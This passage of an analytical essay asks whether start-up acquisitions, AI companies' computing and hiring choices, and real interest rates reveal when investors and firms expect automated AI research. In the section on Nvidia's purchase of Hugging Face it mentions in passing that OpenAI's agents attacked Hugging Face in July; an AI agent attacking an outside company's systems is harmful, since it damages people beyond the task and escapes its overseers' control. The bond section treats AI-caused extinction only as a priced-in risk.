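The larger problem is that *h* covers every threat to the company, such as a rival undercutting it or the maker of the AI model it relies on copying the product. Suppose an owner is indifferent at 24% and attributes 20 percentage points of that to competition. Only 4 points are left for a transition, so the average wait for one is about 25 years instead of four.

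An owner who is exactly indifferent between selling and keeping the company puts the total risk at 24%, so a transition can contribute at most that much. An owner who turns down a fair price must think the total risk is below 24%, but one who sells may think it is far higher, so a completed sale sets no upper limit. These limits apply only to owners who expect a transition to destroy most of their company's value. Someone who rents out AI chips could refuse to sell because they were certain that a transition was a year away.

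### Start-up sales in 2026

Companies are buying more start-ups. Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026) counts 421 acquisitions of companies whose ownership records Carta manages in the first half of the year. That is 16% more than a year earlier and the most in any first half on record.

The previous year's rise was about as large. Walker (2025), in *Early Stage Startup Acquisitions Jumped 30 Percent in H1 2025*, put it at about 18% and attributed all of it to young companies, which buyers wanted mainly for their staff. If founders' fear of a transition had grown much between the two periods, sales should have grown faster in the second, but they didn't.

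Sales are also rare. In the first half of 2025, buyers acquired 1.2% of the start-ups on Carta, which used a broader count here than the one that produced the 421. Among companies that had raised a Series A, usually their first large funding round, the figure was 2.5%. Many of the other 97.5% never got an offer, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Refusals would be more informative than sales, but they rarely become public.

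The founders with the most to fear may be the least able to sell. Carta describes thousands of start-ups founded before ChatGPT that are still looking for a buyer and are tied to the high valuations of 2020 and 2021. Buyers prefer companies that are growing quickly with AI. A sale doesn't always make the owners rich either. Walker notes in *200 Startups on Carta Were Acquired in Q3 2025* that about half of the companies sold that quarter were at the two earliest stages, and warns that not every shareholder in an acquired company makes money.

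Total deal value is a worse guide than the number of deals. Venture-backed companies sold or listed for more than $2 trillion in the first half of 2026, but Carta attributes $1.7 trillion of that to SpaceX's stock-market listing and roughly $300 billion to two acquisitions by SpaceX. If SpaceX had listed a few weeks later, the total would have been about four-fifths lower, but the number of sales would still have been 421. Totals also depend on when analysts count a deal. Candy and Harrison (2026), at JPMorgan, included SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor before it closed.

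The global value of deals across all industries then fell from almost $1.7 trillion in the second quarter to $986 billion in the third, according to Világgazdaság's *Behúzták a kéziféket a világ legnagyobb cégei* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The number of deals worth more than $10 billion fell from 26 to 10. High interest rates were the main cause, but AI contributed by making it harder for executives to judge whether a company would keep its value for five or ten years. Boards took longer to weigh the risks.

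Fear of AI can increase the number of deals by making owners want to sell, or reduce it by making buyers hold back. Someone who expects a short gap could therefore explain either a rise or a fall, in which case neither would be evidence that the gap is short.

Start-ups may also be selling because they can't go public. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) cites a count of only 18 companies going public in the third quarter, with several prominent listings on hold. In Canada, no venture-backed company has made a traditional stock-market debut since 2023, and 26 of the 28 exits in the first nine months of 2026 were mergers or acquisitions, according to BetaKit's *VC exits show year-over-year improvement as acquisitions ramp up* (2026).

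A worried founder can take out some money without selling the whole company. In a tender offer, investors buy some of the shares that founders and staff already own. Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* (2026) reports 71 tender offers in the first half of 2026, worth about $3 billion, three times the value a year earlier. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) links easier share sales to founders who leave early, such as Lilian Weng, who quit Thinking Machines about a year after it raised $2 billion and returned to OpenAI. Axios offers several explanations, including a wish to take the money before AI threatens people's jobs. The theory predicts this motive, but it is only a journalist's suggestion, and nobody has counted how many founders share it.

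### What Nvidia, SpaceX and Google bought

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-hosting company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* gives the terms from Nvidia's regulatory filing as about $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to about $1 billion in shares to keep staff, so at least nine-tenths of the price is for the company itself. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* emphasises Hugging Face's position among developers, more than 18 million of whom use it to share models and data.

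This fits a buyer who expects software to become cheap, since AI might copy the website but not its users. It fits an ordinary chip maker equally well, because Nvidia benefits when developers everywhere can build AI. The deal should close in the first half of 2027. Nvidia bears much of the risk that Hugging Face loses its value before then, so it presumably thinks that is unlikely.

The seller's behaviour is also ambiguous. Hugging Face approached Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion in major open-source AI*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company needed more resources and scale. A year earlier he had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). Shareholders are now due to receive about 70% more than that valuation.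 With growth of 70%, the rule above favours waiting for anyone who put the risk of ruin below about 29%. But Delangue couldn't have known the growth in advance, and an investment would have left the owners with most of their shares anyway.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor looks harder to reconcile with an early transition. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in the summer that "We are in the Singularity", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). If he expects AI to be able to write any program soon, it is strange to pay $60 billion for one that helps people write code.

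But a coding tool also produces data. *OpenAI buys Windsurf* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted Windsurf, a similar product, because such a tool can record whether users are satisfied with what an AI model writes and what they do next. Windsurf ran models from several companies, so OpenAI would have learned about its rivals' models too. Such feedback helps to train better coding agents, so a company that expected AI to improve itself might pay more for a coding tool. SpaceX could also easily afford the $60 billion, which is only 3.5% of the $1.7 trillion that Carta attributes to its listing.

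OpenAI's $3 billion deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (2025) reported, and two other companies divided the business. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Sacra's *Failed OpenAI Windsurf Acquisition* adds that Google also got the chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 employees for that payment, while the start-up Cognition bought the product, the brand and the customers.

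Google therefore paid 80% of OpenAI's price without getting the product or any customers. The theory predicts this if the buyer thinks products will soon be worth little. But a buyer might also do this when a few dozen people have skills that every large AI company wants. Because the deal included a licence, it is impossible to tell how much Google paid for the people.

### Do AI companies' purchases rule out an early transition?

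Sceptics sometimes argue that AI companies' behaviour contradicts their forecasts. They say that if OpenAI really expected AI to be able to build any product within a year or two, it wouldn't spend time on sales teams or buy ordinary software companies.

Many of these purchases were a way to hire people. In January 2026, OpenAI hired the three founders of Convogo, which made software for executive coaches. Storyboard18's *OpenAI acquires Convogo team in latest acqui-hire move* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's ninth acquisition in a year and that it didn't include Convogo's technology. Convogo's product was shut down, as several others had been after earlier deals. The next month, Anthropic bought Vercept for its team's knowledge of how AI can operate ordinary computer programs, and that product was shut down too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand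 the capabilities of AI computer use* (2026). Because the products were shut down, these deals don't show that the buyers expect software to stay valuable.

It has shown that it wants more people. This can make sense even if AI will soon replace them, because new staff can be worth their cost within months. The same goes for tools. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. It explained that its engineers now do more work in parallel, which strains the systems they use to track changes. If an AI company spends $10 billion a year on research and pays $200 million for a tool that makes research 2% more productive, the tool pays for itself in a year. The purchase then makes sense even if the gap is only slightly longer than that.

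Anthropic may have bought Stainless partly to deny its software to competitors. OpenAI and Google used the software to connect developers to their services, and TensorFeed argues that Anthropic's aim was to cut them off. If so, the purchase would make more sense shortly before a transition, when slowing a rival by a few weeks would be worth more than in a market that stayed calm for decades. But Anthropic sells to the same developers, which is reason enough to want a good supplier.

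The sceptics' best evidence is the purchase of firms that help customers use AI. Such firms would be a poor investment if next year's models could provide the same help. OpenAI's deployment business bought one called Northslope in July 2026, its second acquisition since May. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) describes the deal as a bet that this help matters more than better models. *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* (Hornstein) reports a similar deal by a joint venture between Anthropic and Wall Street firms including Blackstone.

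Even so, these deals are compatible with an early transition in AI research. Because most of the economy adopts AI slowly, an AI company might expect automated research in 2027 and still expect hospitals to need help adopting AI in 2030. Customers' payments also help the company buy chips. The joint venture's purchase has to suit Blackstone too, whose expectations may differ from Anthropic's.

Anthropic's decision not to buy Decart points the other way. Anthropic considered paying about $6 billion for the start-up, which makes video models and software for using AI chips more efficiently, but walked away after examining the company closely, according to The Standard's *Anthropic decides not to pursue acquisition of Decart AI*. Mint's *Anthropic walks away from $6 billion deal with Israeli AI startup Decart* lists four agreements for computing power that Anthropic had signed in recent months,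 worth $175 billion in total. A company that expected software to lose its value would buy computing power and turn down Decart, but so would one that had found a problem in Decart's accounts or didn't want a complicated purchase just before selling its own shares.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI expects a transition within two years, and that a company with that expectation would buy ordinary software firms 80% as often as one without it. After seeing OpenAI make such a purchase, they should lower their estimate to 44%. The 80% is a guess, but the sceptics' argument requires a figure close to zero, and the reasons above suggest it is higher than that. A second such purchase would lower the estimate by less than the first if both followed from one strategy.

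### Other reasons to buy and sell

High share prices make acquisitions cheap for the largest companies. *Tech M&A Had a Decent Year* (Renbarger and Weber, 2025) compares two deals of similar size. IBM paid $34 billion for Red Hat in 2019, when IBM was worth barely $100 billion. Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz cost less than 1% of the value of Google's parent company. A bad deal does relatively little harm to a buyer that large, so its purchases reveal less about what it believes.

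Interest rates affect both buyers and sellers. An investor quoted by Renbarger and Weber in December 2025 expected falling rates to help make 2026 a strong year for deals. But by the third quarter, rates were high enough to discourage large purchases with borrowed money. Higher rates also raise the return owners require. If *d* rises from 25% to 30% in the rule above, the hazard rate at which the dental founder should sell falls from 24% to 21%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

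Antitrust policy can also create a deadline for deals. The Trump administration has relaxed its scrutiny of mergers, and according to Világgazdaság, companies may hurry to complete large deals in case the midterm elections lead to stricter enforcement. That would look the same as a rush to sell before an AI transition.

Competition for staff and fear of falling behind explain many of the smaller deals. *Exits*, an investor's collection of posts, describes most AI acquisitions as talent deals at undisclosed prices. *The AI Application Land Grab* argues that large companies buy start-ups in areas where their own products can't compete and they need better people. It cites Meta, whose Llama 4 model was behind the best models. In mid-2025, after Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale, The Information reported that AI start-ups were becoming more willing to sell because competition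 was rising. That September, it described older software companies buying AI start-ups to improve their own products, in what was on course to be the best year for American technology mergers since 2021. So AI start-ups were already selling in large numbers well over a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

The Decoder's *Convogo's founders join OpenAI to close the gap between AI potential* gives another explanation for the AI companies' own deals. As competing models become equally good, OpenAI has to stand out through its products. That need would lead to more acquisitions even if AI progress were slowing.

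### Which deals would be informative?

The best evidence would come from comparing companies that differ mainly in how exposed they are to AI. Suppose one company sells software to dentists and another owns dental clinics. Both are growing at the same rate and are affected by interest rates and antitrust policy. If the software company's price fell relative to the clinics' after news about automated AI research, investors would probably be worried about AI progress, whereas a fall after OpenAI launched a scheduling tool would suggest they were worried about competition from OpenAI.

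Acquisition contracts could reveal more than prices because they contain dates. Buyers often make part of the payment depend on the acquired company's results over the next few years, and require key staff to stay for a set period. An AI company that expected to automate its research within a year would have little reason to pay researchers to stay for four years. If AI companies shortened these periods while still paying high prices, they might expect to need people for less time. But scarce staff can also demand shorter commitments, so the change would be convincing evidence only if the same companies also competed less for new hires.

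Whether sellers prefer shares or cash would also be evidence. A founder who thinks the buyer will benefit from a transition should want the buyer's shares, while one who fears it will ruin both companies should want cash. If many founders selling to software companies moved towards cash but those selling to AI companies did not, the difference would be hard to explain by interest rates.

Any of these signs would probably arrive late, and many contracts stay private. If founders decided to sell because of METR's November report, much of the increase in sales might not appear until Carta counts those from the first half of 2027. That count would come after the AI Futures Project's earliest median date for a superhuman AI researcher.

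## Can company spending show how long the gap is?

Company spending can't show when a sudden transition will come. The largest technology firms are investing as if demand for AI will keep growing very fast, but steady growth in demand could justify that investment even if AI progress doesn't accelerate. How companies divide their spending may reveal more than the totals. For example, a company that expected AI to take over its research soon might turn away paying customers to free chips for that research. Anthropic already does something like this, though it also has more ordinary reasons to.

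### Data centres, AI companies and customers

Technology firms build data centres, AI companies pay to use them, and customers pay the AI companies. Adding up this spending would count some dollars more than once, because Anthropic may spend a customer's payment on computing power from Google, which may then spend it on chips. The three kinds of spending have also grown at very different rates.

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
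|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $257 billion | $497 billion | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing power | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion | 4.3 times |
| Customers' payments to Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $33.2 billion | 13 times |

The first row comes from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish financial site. The other rows follow from figures in Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers the prospectus Anthropic updated before selling shares to the public.

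In April, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) for the year. After their third-quarter results, the total was about $745 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion. When prices rise, computing power grows more slowly than these budgets. More expensive components were one reason Meta raised its budget in April.

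LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be a 56% rise from $745 billion, compared with a 93% rise in the first nine months of 2026. Even the bank's highest figure therefore implies slower percentage growth, although shortages of memory and power may partly explain the slowdown.

Cash also limits how much the firms can invest. Over nine months of 2025, the four firms' businesses brought in $144 billion more than the firms invested, but in the same months of 2026 the difference was $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in those months of 2025. The four firms and Oracle also borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds.

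Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Growth slowed from 2.5-fold in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but that is a poor guide to spending because most of it is an accounting loss from the rising value of notes that investors can swap for Anthropic shares.

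OpenAI's accounts are less public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, with close to half of that $34 billion paid to Microsoft. OpenAI has projected that it will spend $856 billion on computing power through 2030.

### What the investment has to earn

If equipment earns the same amount every year until it wears out or becomes obsolete, the amount it has to earn is

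yearly income = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here *I* is the investment, *r* is the return investors require and *n* is the number of years the equipment lasts. The table uses a return of 10%.

| Equipment lasts | $725 billion, 2026 plans | $1,163 billion, high estimate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $418 billion a year | $670 billion a year |
| 3 years | $292 billion a year | $468 billion a year |
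| 5 years | $191 billion a year | $307 billion a year |

If all the equipment lasts five years, the two years' investments together have to earn almost $500 billion a year from 2028. Customers have to pay more than that, because the firms also have to cover electricity and staff. But some of the money goes on things unrelated to AI, and buildings last much longer than chips.

AI revenue is still well short of this. In April, Gil put the rumoured run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $30 billion each. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic since then, the two would now take in about $136 billion a year, and only part of that would reach data centre owners. Those owners also sell AI to other customers. Microsoft put its AI business's run rate at $37 billion in April, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026), but some of that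 probably comes from OpenAI.

Growth in income can close the difference. If the income from the 2026 equipment doubled every year for five years, it could start at only $35 billion, because it would reach $553 billion in the fifth year. The same chips can earn more each year only if customers pay more for what each chip does, as they have at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third.

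The AI companies' own spending commitments depend on growth in the same way. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once they are fully delivered. At the third quarter's slower growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would pass that level in just over three months. OpenAI's $856 billion in commitments averages $171 billion a year if it covers 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year from its 2025 level, it would exceed that average in 2028. Tripling every year is extremely fast, but it is steady exponential growth, so neither company needs a sudden transition to pay for its commitments.

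AI companies do need growth to continue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and raises the possibility that the weaker third quarter means demand is nearing saturation. Anthropic is also cutting off customers who broke its rules, and they accounted for about 5% to 7% of this year's revenue, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). FutureSearch still expects a revenue run rate of $128 billion by May 2027, with an 80% range from $92 billion to $188 billion.

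Anthropic has some time if growth disappoints. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, and the sale raised another $81 billion. Together, these sums would pay for the five deals for about two years without any revenue.

### From revenue to a date

The clearest published attempt to get from market behaviour to a date is the revenue method that Lifland and colleagues added to their forecasts in August. They compared the annualised revenue of the leading AI company with Epoch AI's capabilities index and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

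future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder. The formula converts that revenue into a score on the index, and their model of AI progress gives the date when a company reaches that score. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), an earlier post by the group, used a cruder version that extrapolated revenue over time. Revenue reached $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The newer method ties revenue to capability, so it can account for slower data-centre construction or for AI that speeds up research.

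Because the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue grew that fast for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow soon and assumed that revenue would multiply by five to seven each year. At that rate, the index rises about 18 to 21 points for each tenfold increase in revenue, instead of 15.

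Kokotajlo's date from this method agrees with his dates from the group's other two methods, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be. All three methods use the same model and rely on his judgement about its settings, although he didn't calculate the dates in advance.

The guess about revenue matters most. The next table shows how many months Anthropic would take to reach three possible thresholds, starting from its run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from the forecasters.

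| Revenue at the milestone | Growth of 3 times a year | 5 times a year | 7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 17 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| $1 trillion | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| $10 trillion | 55 months | 38 months | 31 months |

With fivefold growth, the dates range from July 2027 to September 2029. One reader of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues suggested a less arbitrary threshold, the point when revenue from AI coding exceeds the combined income of all software engineers. But an AI company could stop needing its own engineers while most other firms still employed theirs, or competition could make AI coding so cheap that revenue never got that high.

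Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how much of a company's computing power serves customers and how much profit the company makes from them. The first omission could mislead most shortly before a transition, when accuracy matters most. If a company moved chips from customers to research at that point, it would earn less, and the method would put the transition further away.

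One reader of the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that capabilities could keep rising while competition between similar models held revenue down. Another would trust revenue least of the three methods, because much of it comes from trial projects and from customers whose suppliers help finance them. Such revenue can grow without any improvement in AI.

In the third quarter, an early test of the method, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of 4.6 times a year. This was just below the range the forecasters had assumed, so the method alone would have moved their dates slightly later. Revenue growth therefore didn't reflect the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, partly because customers couldn't yet pay for the unreleased models in METR's data.

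### Chips for customers or for research

A company that expected automated research soon would have a reason to favour its researchers over its customers in its computing spending. Tom's Hardware has figures on how Anthropic divides that spending between the two.

| Share of Anthropic's computing bill | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most 44% | At most 27% |
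| Training, research and internal use | At least 52% | At least 66% |

Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power, so it could probably have sold more of it by giving its researchers less. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, but misleading investors in one is illegal, so its statements deserve more weight than a remark in an interview.

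The shift in spending towards research is the best evidence in the company's accounts that it expects more than steady growth, but it isn't strong evidence. Spending on customers still rose 2.3-fold in a year, and each dollar of it supported about six times as much revenue as before, so customers' smaller share of spending doesn't mean they got less. Companies also need research to make better models when progress is steady. Gil expects AI companies to move chips and people back and forth between products and models, so one shift towards research may soon reverse.

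If a company spent less on serving customers while others were waiting, that would be much harder to explain unless it believed its research was about to produce results. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool. On 10 November the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures of how AI companies allocate their computing power. The proposal is meant to help govern AI, but the disclosures would also help anyone trying to judge how close these companies think a transition is.

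### Contracts and the life of a chip

A company that thought the next few months would be decisive should pay extra for chips now. Anthropic paid extra in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of computing capacity, about half of its computing bill, through short-term deals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that these deals cost significantly more than multiyear ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames them for the company's return to a loss.

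A company that had run out of capacity would do the same, and Anthropic had customers waiting. It has also made commitments worth $895.4 billion in total, running as late as 2045, and it leases Google's chips for five years. Delivery is speeding up. By December, computing power from SpaceXAI alone will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, compared with less than $2 billion a month for all its computing in the second quarter.

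The length of Anthropic's contracts is consistent with expecting either a calm decade or a sudden transition. If AI could do the work of a skilled researcher, the chips that ran it would be worth far more, so a company that foresaw this would want to lock in today's prices for as long as possible. Knowing whether Anthropic paid more for the right to cancel would help show which it expects.

Depreciation schedules, which spread the cost of chips over the years a firm expects to use them, have a similar problem. Shortening the schedule from five years to three would raise the yearly cost of $725 billion of equipment from $145 billion to $242 billion, so firms have good reason to be cautious about it. A transition could make today's chips obsolete sooner by speeding up the design of new ones, or it could keep them useful for longer if better software got more out of them. Gil expects firms to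 keep chips longer than planned simply because new ones are scarce.

### Staff or AI use

Companies that expect AI to replace their staff soon should hire less and spend more on AI. According to Financial Express, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, yet the company's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. Computing costs grew more than fourfold, so Anthropic is spending more on computing per employee, but it is still adding staff quickly rather than replacing them.

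OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. That would pay for another employee at most companies, but OpenAI still plans to double its staff. A new researcher may be worth more to the company if they can direct that much AI, at least until the AI no longer needs directing.

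The evidence from large technology firms is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in April that one or two people could do in a week what once took dozens of employees months. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Microsoft is cutting 4,800 jobs and offering voluntary exits to as many as 60,000 people, while Google's headcount has risen by 7.7%. Both firms can use the best AI models, so access to AI doesn't explain the difference.

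Gil thinks most of the layoffs that companies had attributed to AI by April resulted from hiring too many people when interest rates were near zero. Firms that spend nearly all their cash on data centres also have a reason to save on wages. Gil reports that some companies have begun to ask what the right ratio is between AI use and salaries. A sharp rise in that ratio at AI companies, together with a freeze on hiring researchers, would be a clearer sign than job cuts at Microsoft.

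### Rivalry, fear and a bubble

A firm can invest heavily without expecting a transition, because a small chance of a huge loss may justify the spending. Suppose Meta believed that falling behind in AI would cost it $1 trillion. An extra $10 billion of spending would then pay for itself if it cut the probability of that loss by one percentage point. The $10 billion alone doesn't show whether Meta thinks the danger is likely or remote.

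Zuckerberg's explanation fits this account. On the day Meta raised its budget to as much as $145 billion, he said the company didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard. Lee Sustar, an analyst at Forrester, attributed the firms' bets to the apparent size of the reward for leading in AI. Each firm's spending also gives the others a reason to spend more, so the total can keep rising even if no executive's view of AI changes.

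Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. These commitments make the two firms' data centres look like safer investments, but the commitments depend on the future revenue of a company both firms helped to finance. If that revenue didn't arrive, several companies would find at the same time that they had built too much.

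This could be a bubble, but there is also real demand. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and partners' fees. ynet reports that in the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%. Part of that growth came from AI companies spending investors' money, so it overstates what ordinary customers are paying for AI.

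There could also be both a bubble and an early transition, since investors can overpay for data centres that later prove very important. If lenders lost patience in 2027, firms would build fewer data centres and the gap would probably get longer. But the chips already installed would remain, and AI companies with cash left could rent them cheaply for research.

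## Do interest rates and share prices point to a sudden transition?

Investors as a group don't seem to expect a sudden transition soon. If they were confident of one, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should be several times their late-2026 level of about 3%. But investors may still see a small chance of one with rates at 3%, and economists disagree about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower rates. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because steady growth alone can justify a high price for an AI company.

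### Why expecting riches or death should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, 2023) argues for watching real interest rates because they should rise if many people expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money.

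The standard formula is called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ = 1, another dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The risk of death works like extra impatience, so a 2% chance of extinction each year adds about 2 percentage points to the real rate.

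Investors who are unsure about growth need an average. If they see a 10% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expect 2%, the simple average of the two rates is about 5.8%. That is too high for a long-term bond. In a boom, the repayment would be worth very little to a lender who had become rich, but it can't be worth less than nothing. A 10% chance of a boom therefore takes at most 10% off the bond's price, which over ten years comes to about one percentage point a year. For a bond that lasts *T* years, with *p* as the chance of a boom that starts now, the formula becomes

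r = ρ − ln[(1 − p) · e^(−0.02T) + p · e^(−0.3T)] / T

| Chance of 30% growth | Simple average | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 11.4% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 12.5% | 9.3% | 5.3% |

A 10% chance of a sudden transition would hardly move the 30-year rate, so a low 30-year rate is weak evidence against that chance. Yields on shorter bonds are better evidence about an early transition, and they would also rise sharply if investors feared extinction. If investors saw a 10% chance that everyone would be dead within two years, the two-year yield should rise by about 5 percentage points.

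Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using forecasts from 89 countries and the yields on inflation-linked bonds. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates tended to be about half a point higher. That implies a γ of only about 0.5, but growth of 30% would still give a real rate of 16%. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, and forecasters did not expect growth anywhere near 30% in any of these countries.

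The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This doesn't show that people would respond in the same way to a warning about AI.

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. They were most confident that investors rejected a transition within ten years. The ten-year claim is the stronger of the two, because the table shows that a 30-year yield can reveal little about moderate probabilities.

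### Bond yields before and after METR's report

The yields on the US government's inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) directly measure the real interest rate. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought it was far too low to suggest that investors share the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth, which would itself be astounding.

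By 23 November, real yields were 2.58% on five-year bonds, 2.78% on ten-year bonds and 3.19% on 30-year bonds, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German financial site. If investors expected an early boom, the shortest bond should have the highest yield. Investors usually want extra yield for lending for longer, which could hide a small expectation of a boom but not a large one. A widespread fear of extinction is even harder to reconcile with the yield on an ordinary two-year bond, which was 4.66% on 20 November before subtracting inflation.

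METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November, so yields after that date are a rough test of whether the report changed investors' minds. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) gives the daily figures for 6 to 16 November, and *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) gives the auction results.

| Date in 2026 | 10-year real yield | Context |
|---|---|---|
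| 23 July | 2.44% | Auction |
| September | 2.65% | Auction |
| 6 November | 2.63% | Day after METR's report |
| 13 November | 2.91% | End of a week of inflation worries |
| 16 November | 2.92% | |
| 19 November | 2.90% | Auction, and Anthropic's first day of trading |
| 23 November | 2.78% | After a fall in AI shares |

The yield rose by 0.29 points in ten days, the direction Chow and colleagues would predict. The November auction produced the highest real yield for a ten-year bond since July 2002. If METR's report had caused the entire rise, the formula above would imply an extra 3% chance of explosive growth. The report probably caused much less of it. Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* reports stubborn inflation in the week to 13 November, along with warnings from officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose policy rate affects all other rates. The comparison would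 also exclude any immediate reaction to METR's report, because the figure for 6 November would already include it.

The ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November. A new 10% chance of explosive growth would cause a rise of roughly that size, but the rise has several competing explanations.

The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING estimate AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly because investors expect more growth. They think inflation and government deficits matter more. A fifth of a one-point rise is 0.2 points. In the formula, that could come from a 2% chance of 30% growth or, without any sudden transition, from everyone expecting ordinary growth to be 0.2 points higher.

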